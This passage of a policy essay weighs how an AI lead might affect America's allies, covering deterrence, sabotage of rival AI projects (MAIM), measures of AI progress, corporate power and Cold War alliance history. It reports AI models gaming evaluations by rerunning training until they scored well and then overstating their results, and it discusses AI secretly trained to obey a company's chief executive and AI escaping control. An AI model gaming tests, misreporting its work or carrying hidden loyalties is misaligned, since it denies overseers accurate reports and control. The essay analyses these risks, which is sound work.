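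Japan and South Korea have no second protector of this kind. If Fearon is right, they have a strong reason to consider building nuclear weapons, which would protect them from invasion in a way that memory chips cannot. But the United States could respond by withdrawing its support before the weapons were ready, when both countries would need it most.

The protector might also withhold some AI from South Korea to avoid a nuclear war. South Korea already plans to attack North Korean missiles with conventional weapons in a crisis, and the Modern War Institute asks what would happen if it acquired much better AI for finding them. North Korea might fire its missiles before it lost them. An American government could reasonably refuse to lend such a system, even to an ally it trusted completely.

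### What nuclear weapons cannot deter

Suppose Washington suspended the AI that British hospitals and power companies used to protect their networks, and offered to restore it if Britain relaxed its rules on American technology companies. No prime minister could credibly threaten nuclear war in response, because the United States would only have stopped providing a service, and carrying out the threat would destroy Britain. Washington could make ten such demands over ten years, and none would be important enough to risk a nuclear war.

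Nuclear states have often failed to deter economic pressure. Russia has one of the world's two largest arsenals, but it could not prevent sanctions after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. North Korea's weapons have helped keep its government in power through decades of sanctions, but they have not made the country richer. An ally that lost access to frontier AI might similarly keep its territory safe while its companies fell further behind.

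Nuclear weapons are also unhelpful against subversion. The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 warheads when it broke up in 1991. Fearon expects AI to make influence campaigns better at spreading distrust, and considers this and easier access to biological and chemical weapons greater dangers than conquest by an AI superpower. A government attacked in these ways may not know whom to threaten in return. Allies might therefore need their protector's AI to detect an influence campaign or design a vaccine, even if no foreign army could invade them.

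Fearon's argument is mainly about whether AI would help one state take territory from another, so it addresses only part of the worry about dependence. France, for example, could be impossible to conquer but still unable to refuse an American request. The argument weakens Amadori and colleagues' bleakest prediction, that an ally would have no recourse no matter what its protector did, but it is much less effective against Negele and colleagues' account of economic dependence.

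### If leaders believe that an arsenal is vulnerable

Governments might believe that an AI could carry out a disarming strike even if none could. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in another chapter of the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to stability than the facts. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces, they might attack the American AI programme first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that the "mere impression" of such a capability could undermine deterrence.

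False beliefs could also change how allies behave. If a French government wrongly believed that American AI had made French submarines easy to find, it might give way in disputes where it could have held firm. It might also stop paying for submarines that still worked. A protector could gain some of the benefits of superiority just by convincing others that it was superior.

Governments can act quickly on false information. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to produce a false intelligence report in spring 2026. It described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials would presumably check a claim about a disarming strike much more carefully than one about a ship's cargo.

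Mueller does not expect such fears to lead easily to war. The harm from a war between great powers is obvious, and leaders usually avoid risks that large. China might also prefer to let the Americans make the breakthroughs and then copy them. He advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AI could do for its military, though he acknowledges that AI companies have good commercial reasons to do so.

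### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A rival that expected to lose its deterrent, or to lose every contest short of nuclear war, might act before that happened. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate others through AI. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. A sensible government would foresee this and not make the bid.

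The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They want governments to make the threat safer by explaining which activities would provoke sabotage, agreeing to inspections and starting with mild measures. Their clearest red line is a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human involvement.

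If MAIM worked, allies would benefit without having to threaten anyone. Their protector would never get far enough ahead to stop needing them, so they would keep most of the bargaining power they have now.

But rivals would need to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. A government might miss a real bid for dominance, or bomb a harmless cloud-computing project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least encourages inspections. Their reply is fair, but inspections would take years to negotiate,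 and governments would have to rely on spies in the meantime.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state threatened with sabotage may as well carry on. It would lose its AI programme by giving in, just as it would if it were sabotaged, and the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the leader down and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if it pressed ahead anyway, everyone would know its intentions and could take stronger measures. This shows that sabotage could delay the leader, but not that the leader would stop.

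Critics also doubt that rivals could act quickly enough. David Abecassis argues that AI might go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. Some critics object that a victim of sabotage may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can stop a project even if the attacker is never identified.

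Much also depends on whether the milder kinds of sabotage keep working. If AI made software very secure, rivals could no longer disrupt a project quietly, and would have to choose between missiles and doing nothing.

### Hosting the leader's data centres

MAIM would make it more dangerous for an ally to host its protector's computers. Suppose an American company trained its most advanced models in Norway. A Russian cyberattack on the data centre might spread to the Norwegian power grid, and a missile would land on Norwegian soil. Russia might prefer to attack a site in Norway rather than one in Texas if it thought Americans would be less willing to go to war over the Norwegian site.

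It makes sense for the protector to spread data centres among its allies. Mueller lists this kind of redundancy among the ways to discourage an attack, because an enemy that destroyed one site would gain little. Each host would accept some danger to make the whole system safer, and could reasonably ask for air defences and guaranteed access to the models in return.

The host and the protector might also disagree about where to build data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Mueller notes that building near civilians can make a threat of retaliation more believable, because an attack would be more likely to escalate. A protector might see some advantage in this, but Norwegians living next to the data centre would not.

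A host could reduce the danger of attack by allowing a data centre to serve customers but not to train frontier models or run automated AI research. That would still allow the compute-for-access deals that Leicht proposes. Rivals would have little reason to attack such a site if they believed it was following the restriction. They might doubt this, because the same chips can often do both kinds of work and the company could switch without visibly changing the building.

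Hosts might also gain some influence over how the leader develops AI. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a state's allies would have good reason to worry if it let AI design its own successors, since they too would suffer if the AI escaped control. A host such as Norway could insist on the right to cut the power if a company did this on its territory. Mueller suggests that Beijing might feel less threatened by a multinational AI project if it expected America's allies to have a moderating influence. But an American government that took Norway's right seriously would probably keep its most sensitive research at home, which would make Norway safer but less influential.

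## How large and lasting the lead would be

Amadori and his co-authors expect a modest lead in AI to grow until nobody can resist the state that holds it. Sceptics expect rivals to catch up before the leader has done much with its advantage. Who is right depends on how long followers need to match the leader's AI and how long the leader needs to turn better AI into wealth and weapons. Suppose the United States were a year ahead of China and needed five years to build a missile defence that its new AI had designed. By the time the defence worked, Chinese engineers would have had equally good AI for four years. But if the United States could do something decisive with its AI within six months, a year's lead would be enough.

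### How fast AI is improving

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, mostly in software, and works out how long a task each model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a person would take, and the AI is usually several times faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

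The argument that a lead compounds also depends on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR looked for this evidence at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

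Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than double the research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power, and extra research labour directly speeds up only the algorithms. If each had supplied half of earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to very roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

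This arithmetic can support either side. If AI has already multiplied research labour by ten, it might soon multiply it by a hundred, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But each further doubling of the pace would need far more labour than the last, while the supply of chips for experiments would grow much more slowly. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the example of the physicists at Los Alamos, who would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. After reading its report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward. They now think that by the end of 2027 a company would probably rather dismiss all its human researchers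 than give up its AI ones.

AI has performed less impressively in direct tests of its ability to do research. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recently published human technique that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results, so a person would have to check all their work. Newer models also fell short of the human technique, even though their training data probably included it.

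METR has found a similar weakness. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). And when Epoch tried six models on its own office work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

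These results are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, because AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. People there still choose the research directions and notice when a result is too good to be true. AI would probably have to do both for a lead to grow beyond everyone else's reach, and in autumn 2026 it could not. It might learn to quite soon, though. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and say the models they tested did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

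### How far behind the others are

In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over China at several months or more. A test in July gives some idea of the difference in capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attack a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 is open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run it. It got to step 17 of 32 on average, whereas the leading American models got to 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers did.

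Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March that the best public model of early 2026 completed just over half of an attack that seems similar. If the tests are comparable, the best open-weight model was about half a year behind in this skill.

The lead looked much longer than half a year on a harder test. Models were asked to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. An ally defending itself with Kimi K3 might do well enough against ordinary criminals but badly against anyone with a better model.

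In December 2025, Negele and colleagues wrote that European companies' own models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The lead could be longer than anyone outside the companies can tell, because an ally that compares public models sees only what companies have chosen to sell. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only from data that include its unreleased models.

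The gap between countries is much wider in computing power than in models. The Council on Foreign Relations figures quoted earlier, 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, date from May 2025, and both countries have added a lot of capacity since. But Woodward and Rogoyski put their combined share at about 90 per cent in August 2026. Negele and colleagues found that Europe hosts only 5 per cent, and some of that belongs to American companies.

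Computing power limits how many copies of a model a country can run, as well as how good a model it can train. Even with a model as good as America's, Europe could run only about a fifteenth as many copies on these figures. This shortfall would matter a great deal to a government trying to check all the software in its hospitals and power stations before an attacker did. Catching up also gets more expensive each year. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 annually, so if one costs $1 billion now, a frontier model in three years would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion.

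### What a nine-month lag amounts to

A European company in the middle of Negele and colleagues' range would be nine months behind. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would double two and a half times in nine months, so the leader's AI could complete tasks about 5.7 times as long (2 to the power of 2.5). If the European model could complete a task that takes a person four hours, the leader's could complete one that takes a person about 23 hours.

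The leader would not be 5.7 times as powerful. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success. Most jobs are messier and depend on knowing the people and history involved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but it is hard to explain such a large gap that way.

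Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Estimates of how quickly time horizons double are more reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

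Power also often depends on whether AI can do a particular thing at all. A 5.7-fold lead in task length adds little if both sides' models can find a flaw in a power grid's software, but if only one side's can, the other may be defenceless. The browser test was nearer to the second case, with 20 successes against none.

The core argument of Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) is that a lead can become more important even if rivals fall no further behind in time. If AI research sped up so that task lengths doubled every 1.8 months, a nine-month lead would mean the leader's AI could do tasks 32 times as long as its rivals' AI could, and the rivals would barely be able to understand the leader's tools.

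But a follower that stayed nine months behind would get each of those tools nine months later. To gain lasting control, the leader would have to use that time to do something its rivals couldn't undo, such as disabling their AI programmes or weapons. Otherwise it would have to keep improving its tools fast enough that old ones were always useless against new ones. If progress stopped for lack of good ideas, the lead would disappear nine months later.

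### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They distinguish improving AI from building useful products with it, and argue that getting people and organisations to change how they work takes much longer than either. Factories gained little from electricity for decades. Many owners just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor, and the big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies have to learn from experience what they can trust it to do.

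Allies have less to fear if reorganising a country around AI takes much longer than catching up on models. The United States might have a much better model in 2028 but need 15 years to reorganise its hospitals, factories and armed forces around it. Japan could be a year behind in models and still finish first if it reorganised in 10 years.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies better to hospitals than to AI companies and hackers. An AI company can use a new model the day it finishes training, because it has no regulator to satisfy and its staff want to use it. A hacker doesn't need to know that an attack is safe before trying it. Slow adoption would even hurt an ally's defenders, who have to test each patch before installing it in a working power station. So the economy could change slowly while AI research and cyberattacks sped up, and a lead would first become dangerous in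 those two areas.

How quickly AI spreads also determines how far economies would diverge. The table applies to economies of any starting size and assumes that the leader grows by 30 per cent a year. All of the growth rates are assumptions, and 30 per cent is extreme compared with the average of about 10 per cent that China achieved during its three fastest decades.

| Ally's situation | Ally's assumed growth | Shift in the leader's favour after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
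|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to advanced AI | 3% | 1.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Older or open-weight models only | 10% | 1.2-fold | 2.3-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Access to the leader's AI | 20% | 1.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |

The American economy is now about seven times the size of Japan's. On these assumptions, in ten years it would be about 70 times the size if Japan had no access, and about 16 times with access. Japan would be more than four and a half times as rich with access as without. That is a very good reason to accept an American offer, but it would also give Washington a lot of leverage, because it could threaten to cut off Japan's access.

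The first column of results is more encouraging, because one year without access would leave Japan only slightly further behind. Japan could therefore refuse a demand and spend a year or two looking for another supplier. Economic dependence would build up over several years, during which an ally could notice it happening, whereas a cyberattack could do its damage in a day.

### From a better model to a stronger military

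Besides designing new weapons, a state that wanted to conquer others with AI would have to test them, produce them in quantity, get them to the right places and train people to use them. AI could speed up all of these steps, but by very different amounts.

Testing weapons is slow because some things can only be learned from physical trials. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001. The plane first flew in 2006 and entered service with the US Marines in 2015, but the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until 2024. Better simulations would have made many test flights unnecessary, and AI could analyse each flight overnight. But testers would still have to fire real missiles at real targets, and no test can show how an enemy will adapt.

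Even a simple weapon takes time to mass-produce. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States urgently needed more artillery shells, which it had been making for generations. By 2025 it had increased output from about 14,000 a month to about 40,000. AI could plan the factories and run their machines, but it couldn't immediately supply the steel, explosives and machine tools. Robots that built more robots would eventually remove much of this delay, but they would have to start from today's small numbers, and the factories that make them are mostly in Asia.

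Deployment needs ships, bases, links to older equipment and often a host country's permission. AI would help plan a deployment but do little to provide these. AI might save the most time in training, because a pilot takes years to train, whereas software that has learned to fly a drone can be copied to every drone the same day. This assumes that commanders trust the software, which they might not do until they had seen it used in combat.

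Suppose a weapon took ten years to field, with three years each for design, testing and production, and one for deployment and training. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 7.3 years. To field the weapon within a year, AI would have to make the whole process ten times as fast. A leader nine months ahead would need an even larger speedup to field it before its rival caught up.

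Some weapons avoid most of these steps. Cyberweapons need no factories, and cheap drones need only simple ones. Ukraine produced more than a million drones in 2024 after making very few before the war, and its engineers rewrite the drones' software within weeks when Russian jamming changes. An early AI lead would therefore probably show up first in hacking and small drones, then in missiles, and last in ships and submarines. Allies might need help against AI-enabled cyberattacks years before any state could overrun them.

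Military history offers little evidence that one invention brings dominance. Britain used the first tanks in 1916, but the First World War lasted another two years. France had plenty of good tanks in 1940, but Germany defeated it mainly by using tanks better. HMS Dreadnought, a battleship Britain launched in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and Germany began building similar ships the following year.

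The atomic bomb is the hardest case for sceptics, because it was a revolutionary weapon and the United States alone had it for four years. Yet the monopoly did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, partly because production lagged far behind invention. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans had only about 50 bombs, and they flew in food and coal rather than use the bombs.

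One side in a war has sometimes had an overwhelming advantage. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats killed about 12,000 of its opponents and lost fewer than 50 men. That gap had built up over many decades of industrial growth and covered everything from steel to railways. If AI could produce such a gap in two or three years, the usual reassurance from history would not apply. But AI would have to speed up mines and factories as well as research, and so far almost all the evidence that it speeds up work comes from software.

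### Who would hold the lead

The discussion so far has treated the leader as a state, but companies own the most capable AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

Cotra asks what would happen if one company pulled far ahead. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, but if AI greatly accelerated research, a few months might be enough for one to develop AI that no one else could defend against. The police and armed forces might then have to rely on that company's AI to protect them from the same AI. If the company had secretly trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect have staffed itself with foreign agents. If the company instead kept its best AI to itself,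 Cotra thinks it might quickly develop weapons that threatened the American military.

The part about weapons is the least convincing. Cotra does not explain how a company would build them, and a company would face the same delays as a state but have no test ranges, munitions plants or soldiers. Officials could cut off its electricity long before it had an arsenal, if they noticed in time. Hidden loyalties in the government's own AI are a more serious danger, because the government would install them itself.

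The American government can still give AI companies orders, as it did to Anthropic with the export-control order of June 2026. But it has also come to depend on them. The American military was using Anthropic's Claude in its operations in Iran when the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks the government is much more likely to at least partly nationalise AI companies than to let one of them overpower it.

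An ally therefore has to think about two possible protectors, Washington and an AI company, because an agreement with either would be worth little if the other could ignore or cancel it. The ally might benefit from their rivalry for a while, as Leicht hopes, but it could also have to satisfy both. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that companies could cut weaker states off from AI in disputes over taxes or the moderation of online content. Britain already taxes the revenues of large technology companies, and a company that protected British hospitals would be in a strong position to object.

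Cotra suggests two remedies, and would have a third party check that companies complied with both. The first is to require companies to sell any model they use internally. If Washington allowed exports, this would help allies a lot, because it would stop a company from building a hidden lead. But it would have obliged Anthropic to sell Claude Mythos Preview to anyone, including hackers, as soon as its staff began using it.

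The other is to require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A model that obeyed American law might refuse to help its maker seize power in Washington. But that law, like the limits Amodei proposes, mainly protects people in the United States.

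## What nuclear protection did to allies' freedom of action

Since the late 1940s, American allies have relied on a far more powerful protector. Few could have held off the Soviet Union alone, but they kept arguing with Washington about trade, wars and weapons, and sometimes won. Their experience is the closest test there is of whether protected allies lose their freedom of action.

### Trading autonomy for security

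In *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), the political scientist James Morrow argued that an alliance between a strong state and a weak one is usually a trade, in which the weak state gains security and the strong one gains autonomy. Older theories had treated alliances as a way for states to combine their armies. Morrow defined security as a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it already likes, and autonomy as its freedom to pursue changes it wants (quoted in Miyaoka, *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*). A strong state gains autonomy when an ally lets it use bases to project power, or gives it some control over the ally's foreign and domestic policies.

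A simplified version of the model needs only four quantities. Let A be the amount of autonomy that the ally gives up, and V the most it would give up for the protection on offer. Let C be what the protection costs the protector, and b the benefit the protector gets from each unit of A. The ally gains if A is less than V, and the protector gains if bA is greater than C. Both therefore gain whenever

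C/b < A < V.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that V is 30, C is 10 and b is 1. Any concession between 10 and 30 would leave both sides better off. An ally that could get equally good protection elsewhere for a concession of 15 would have no reason to concede more. If a new threat raised V to 50, the protector could ask for more without offering anything extra.

Morrow tested the theory on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, of which 76 were asymmetric. Asymmetric alliances lasted longer on average in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, according to a passage reproduced in *Literature Review* (2011), a blog post. One reason Morrow gave is that a weak ally mostly contributes things like bases, which are worth about the same to the protector whether the ally's army grows or shrinks, while two equal allies have to renegotiate whenever one of them gets stronger. Scott Bennett later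 studied 207 alliances in *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration, 1816–1984* and found that the key elements of the trade affected how long alliances lasted, much as Morrow's theory predicts.

But an alliance can last because the ally is content or because it has no way out, and we can't tell which from these figures. Miyaoka's study of Japan suggests that concessions can outlast the weakness that led to them. Morrow expected an ally with growing forces to demand more autonomy. Japan's military spending has risen for most of the time since the 1960s, and Japan now plans with the United States how to respond to attacks on other countries as well as on itself. Yet the area of American bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan has helped to pay for the American troops there since 1978.

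Miyaoka attributes this partly to American officials' worry that if they give up a base they will never get it back, and partly to the Japanese government's desire to keep American troops there as a tripwire that would bring the United States into any war. Japan may therefore have kept the bases willingly. Still, an ally that let its protector's software into its power grid during an emergency might find it just as hard to remove later, even if its own engineers had become capable of doing the work.

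### Pressure through money and supplies

The United States forced Britain to abandon a war in 1956 without threatening to withdraw its military protection. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France joined the attack two days later. Washington wanted their troops out and could easily force them to leave, because speculators were selling pounds and the Bank of England was running out of dollars to buy them with (Boughton, *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, 2001).

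Britain needed help from the United States or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where it could borrow a large sum only with American support. The American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, replied that help would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Britain agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, but Humphrey still insisted on a full withdrawal. On 4 December the British government would have to announce that its reserves had fallen below $2 billion, which markets would take as a sign that it might devalue the pound. The cabinet gave in just before the deadline and set a date for withdrawal. Humphrey immediately proposed an IMF package of $1.3 billion.

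Britain kept its alliance, its exchange rate and its nuclear weapons after Suez, though the weapons had been no use to it in the dispute. The episode took five weeks. Suez is probably a better guide to an AI cut-off than any purely military case, because the United States only had to withhold something Britain urgently needed. It also shows that an ally can lose a dispute even if nobody questions the promise to defend it.

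French leaders concluded from Suez that they needed to be able to act without the United States, while British leaders decided to stay close to it. The British choice led to a different kind of dependence. In 1960 Washington offered Britain Skybolt, an air-launched missile that would keep British bombers useful for longer. President Kennedy cancelled American production plans in 1962 because the missile was late and over budget. The decision may not have been meant to pressure Britain, but it left Britain without a way to keep its deterrent viable in the long term.

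Kennedy and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter at Nassau that December. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* records the terms. Macmillan turned down an offer to share the cost of finishing Skybolt and obtained Polaris missiles instead. Britain would build the submarines and warheads for them. Kennedy wanted the British force to be part of a NATO force, and Macmillan agreed, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake".

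The Spectator (1962) pointed out within days of the Nassau statement that everything depended on who would judge whether Britain's supreme national interests were at stake. If the Americans did, Britain had given up its independent deterrent, and if the British did, assigning the submarines to NATO changed rather little. The statement left the decision to Britain, so Britain kept the right to use the missiles, but it could not make or replace them. The same is true of its Trident missiles today.

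An AI agreement could include a clause like the one Macmillan obtained. Japan might accept limits on how it used a borrowed model, except when its government judged that the country's survival was at stake. Japan could rely on the clause only if it had its own copy of the model and could lift the limits itself, much as Britain has its own submarines.

### The weapons that allies gave up

American governments often tolerated disagreement from allies, but were much less tolerant of allies that wanted their own nuclear weapons. West Germany had one of the strongest guarantees the United States has ever given, which included a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons that West German soldiers could physically access. Its leaders were still interested in a German bomb because they could not be sure that later American governments would keep the promise.

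During the Cold War, 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons, according to figures that Miller (2016) quotes in *Article Review 50*, a review of work by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that it took more than promises to stop West Germany from building a bomb. Washington also threatened to leave it undefended if it built one, and assured it of continued protection if it did not. Kennedy also warned that he would withdraw all American troops unless West Germany cut back its security cooperation with France.

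In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), Alexander Lanoszka doubts that threats of abandonment explain much. If an ally wants nuclear weapons because it fears abandonment, threatening to abandon it should make it want them more. He thinks a protector does better to use its economic and technological power, and that the United States had severe difficulty restraining West Germany. Miller finds Gerzhoy's account of the threats convincing but thinks it is unclear what reassured the Germans. They became interested in a bomb again when President Johnson dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force.

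South Korea's case fits Lanoszka's argument better. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there. In 1974 American officials learned that South Korea was negotiating to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel (Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). Running without interruption for a year, the plant could have produced enough plutonium for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

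Washington told Park's government to cancel the plant. The American ambassador warned that the plant was endangering an American loan for South Korea's next nuclear reactor, and possibly all future American support for its nuclear power programme. South Korean ministers repeatedly refused, and complained that Japan was buying a much larger plant from France. American officials then linked the issue to the alliance itself. In a document released by the National Security Archive, they proposed telling South Korea that cancellation was key to "sustaining our overall bilateral relationship". Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, and France, which was selling it the plant, cooperated with Washington. South Korea gave way in January 1976.

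Park may have got something in return. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* describes scholars who believe that Park was always willing to trade the programme away, and delayed the decision so that he could discuss compensation. South Korea remained interested in the bomb after giving up the plant. Hayes and Moon, in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, date Park's attempt to obtain nuclear weapons technology from 1972 to 1978, and Lanoszka reports that South Korea was still violating nuclear safeguards in the early 1980s. White House staff had warned in 1975 that South Korea would have the same reasons to want a bomb even if Washington stopped the plant.

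South Korea kept its American protection and its nuclear power industry. President Carter later planned to withdraw all American ground troops but changed his mind. West Germany kept the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel. It also kept a good deal of freedom in other matters. In 1982, for example, it joined Britain, France and Italy in defying American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions within months.

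So West Germany could refuse its protector on important questions, but it could not acquire the means to do without one. If an AI umbrella followed this pattern, allies might win disputes over food standards or technology taxes but meet much stronger resistance if they tried to build their own frontier model.

The pattern might not hold, for two reasons. Washington accepted British and French nuclear weapons and even supplied missiles for the British ones. American leaders have also sometimes wanted allies to depend on them less. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how successive administrations in the first decade of the Cold War tried to build up France and West Germany so that American troops could leave Europe. They failed, which suggests that a protector can also find the arrangement hard to leave.

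### Allies that refused

France broke with American military plans in 1966 but remained under American protection. Washington wanted to keep its bases in France and to keep French forces in NATO's integrated command, under which an American general would lead the allied armies in a war. President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from the command and told allied troops and headquarters to leave the country. In his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, he promised that France would stay in the treaty and fight beside its allies.

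Prospect's *The way we were* reports that American officials were so angry that they drafted a reply meant to turn western Europeans, and perhaps the French themselves, against de Gaulle. But Johnson did not threaten to withdraw protection from France, and it is hard to see how he could have done so. A Soviet army would have had to cross West Germany to reach France, and the United States was going to defend West Germany anyway. France also had its own nuclear weapons by then. France stayed outside the integrated command until 2009.

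New Zealand had no such advantages and lost its guarantee. Its Labour government, elected in 1984, banned ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The United States would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so in early 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan. Washington wanted the ban lifted, partly because it feared other allies would copy it. The United States cancelled military exercises, cut back intelligence sharing, and in August 1986 suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand.

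New Zealand kept the ban and made it law in 1987. It also kept its alliance with Australia and its trade with the United States, which imposed no economic sanctions. Relations slowly recovered, and in 2016 an American warship visited under New Zealand's rules. New Zealand could hold out because nobody was threatening to invade it. In Morrow's terms, its V was low, so the United States was asking for more than the protection was worth.

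South Korea and West Germany faced hostile armies across their borders and were much more careful. The same difference appeared during the Vietnam War, when Johnson asked allies for troops. Britain sent none, while South Korea sent about 50,000 at the peak and received American money and equipment in return. An ally's freedom seems to have depended at least as much on its enemies as on its protector. Allies would therefore lose the most freedom under an AI umbrella if AI-enabled attacks made every country feel as exposed as South Korea did.

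Judging by these disputes may overstate how much freedom allies had. Historians can study the demands that allies resisted, but an ally that guessed what Washington wanted and did it without being asked would have left little record of doing so.

### Europe's doubts about the guarantee

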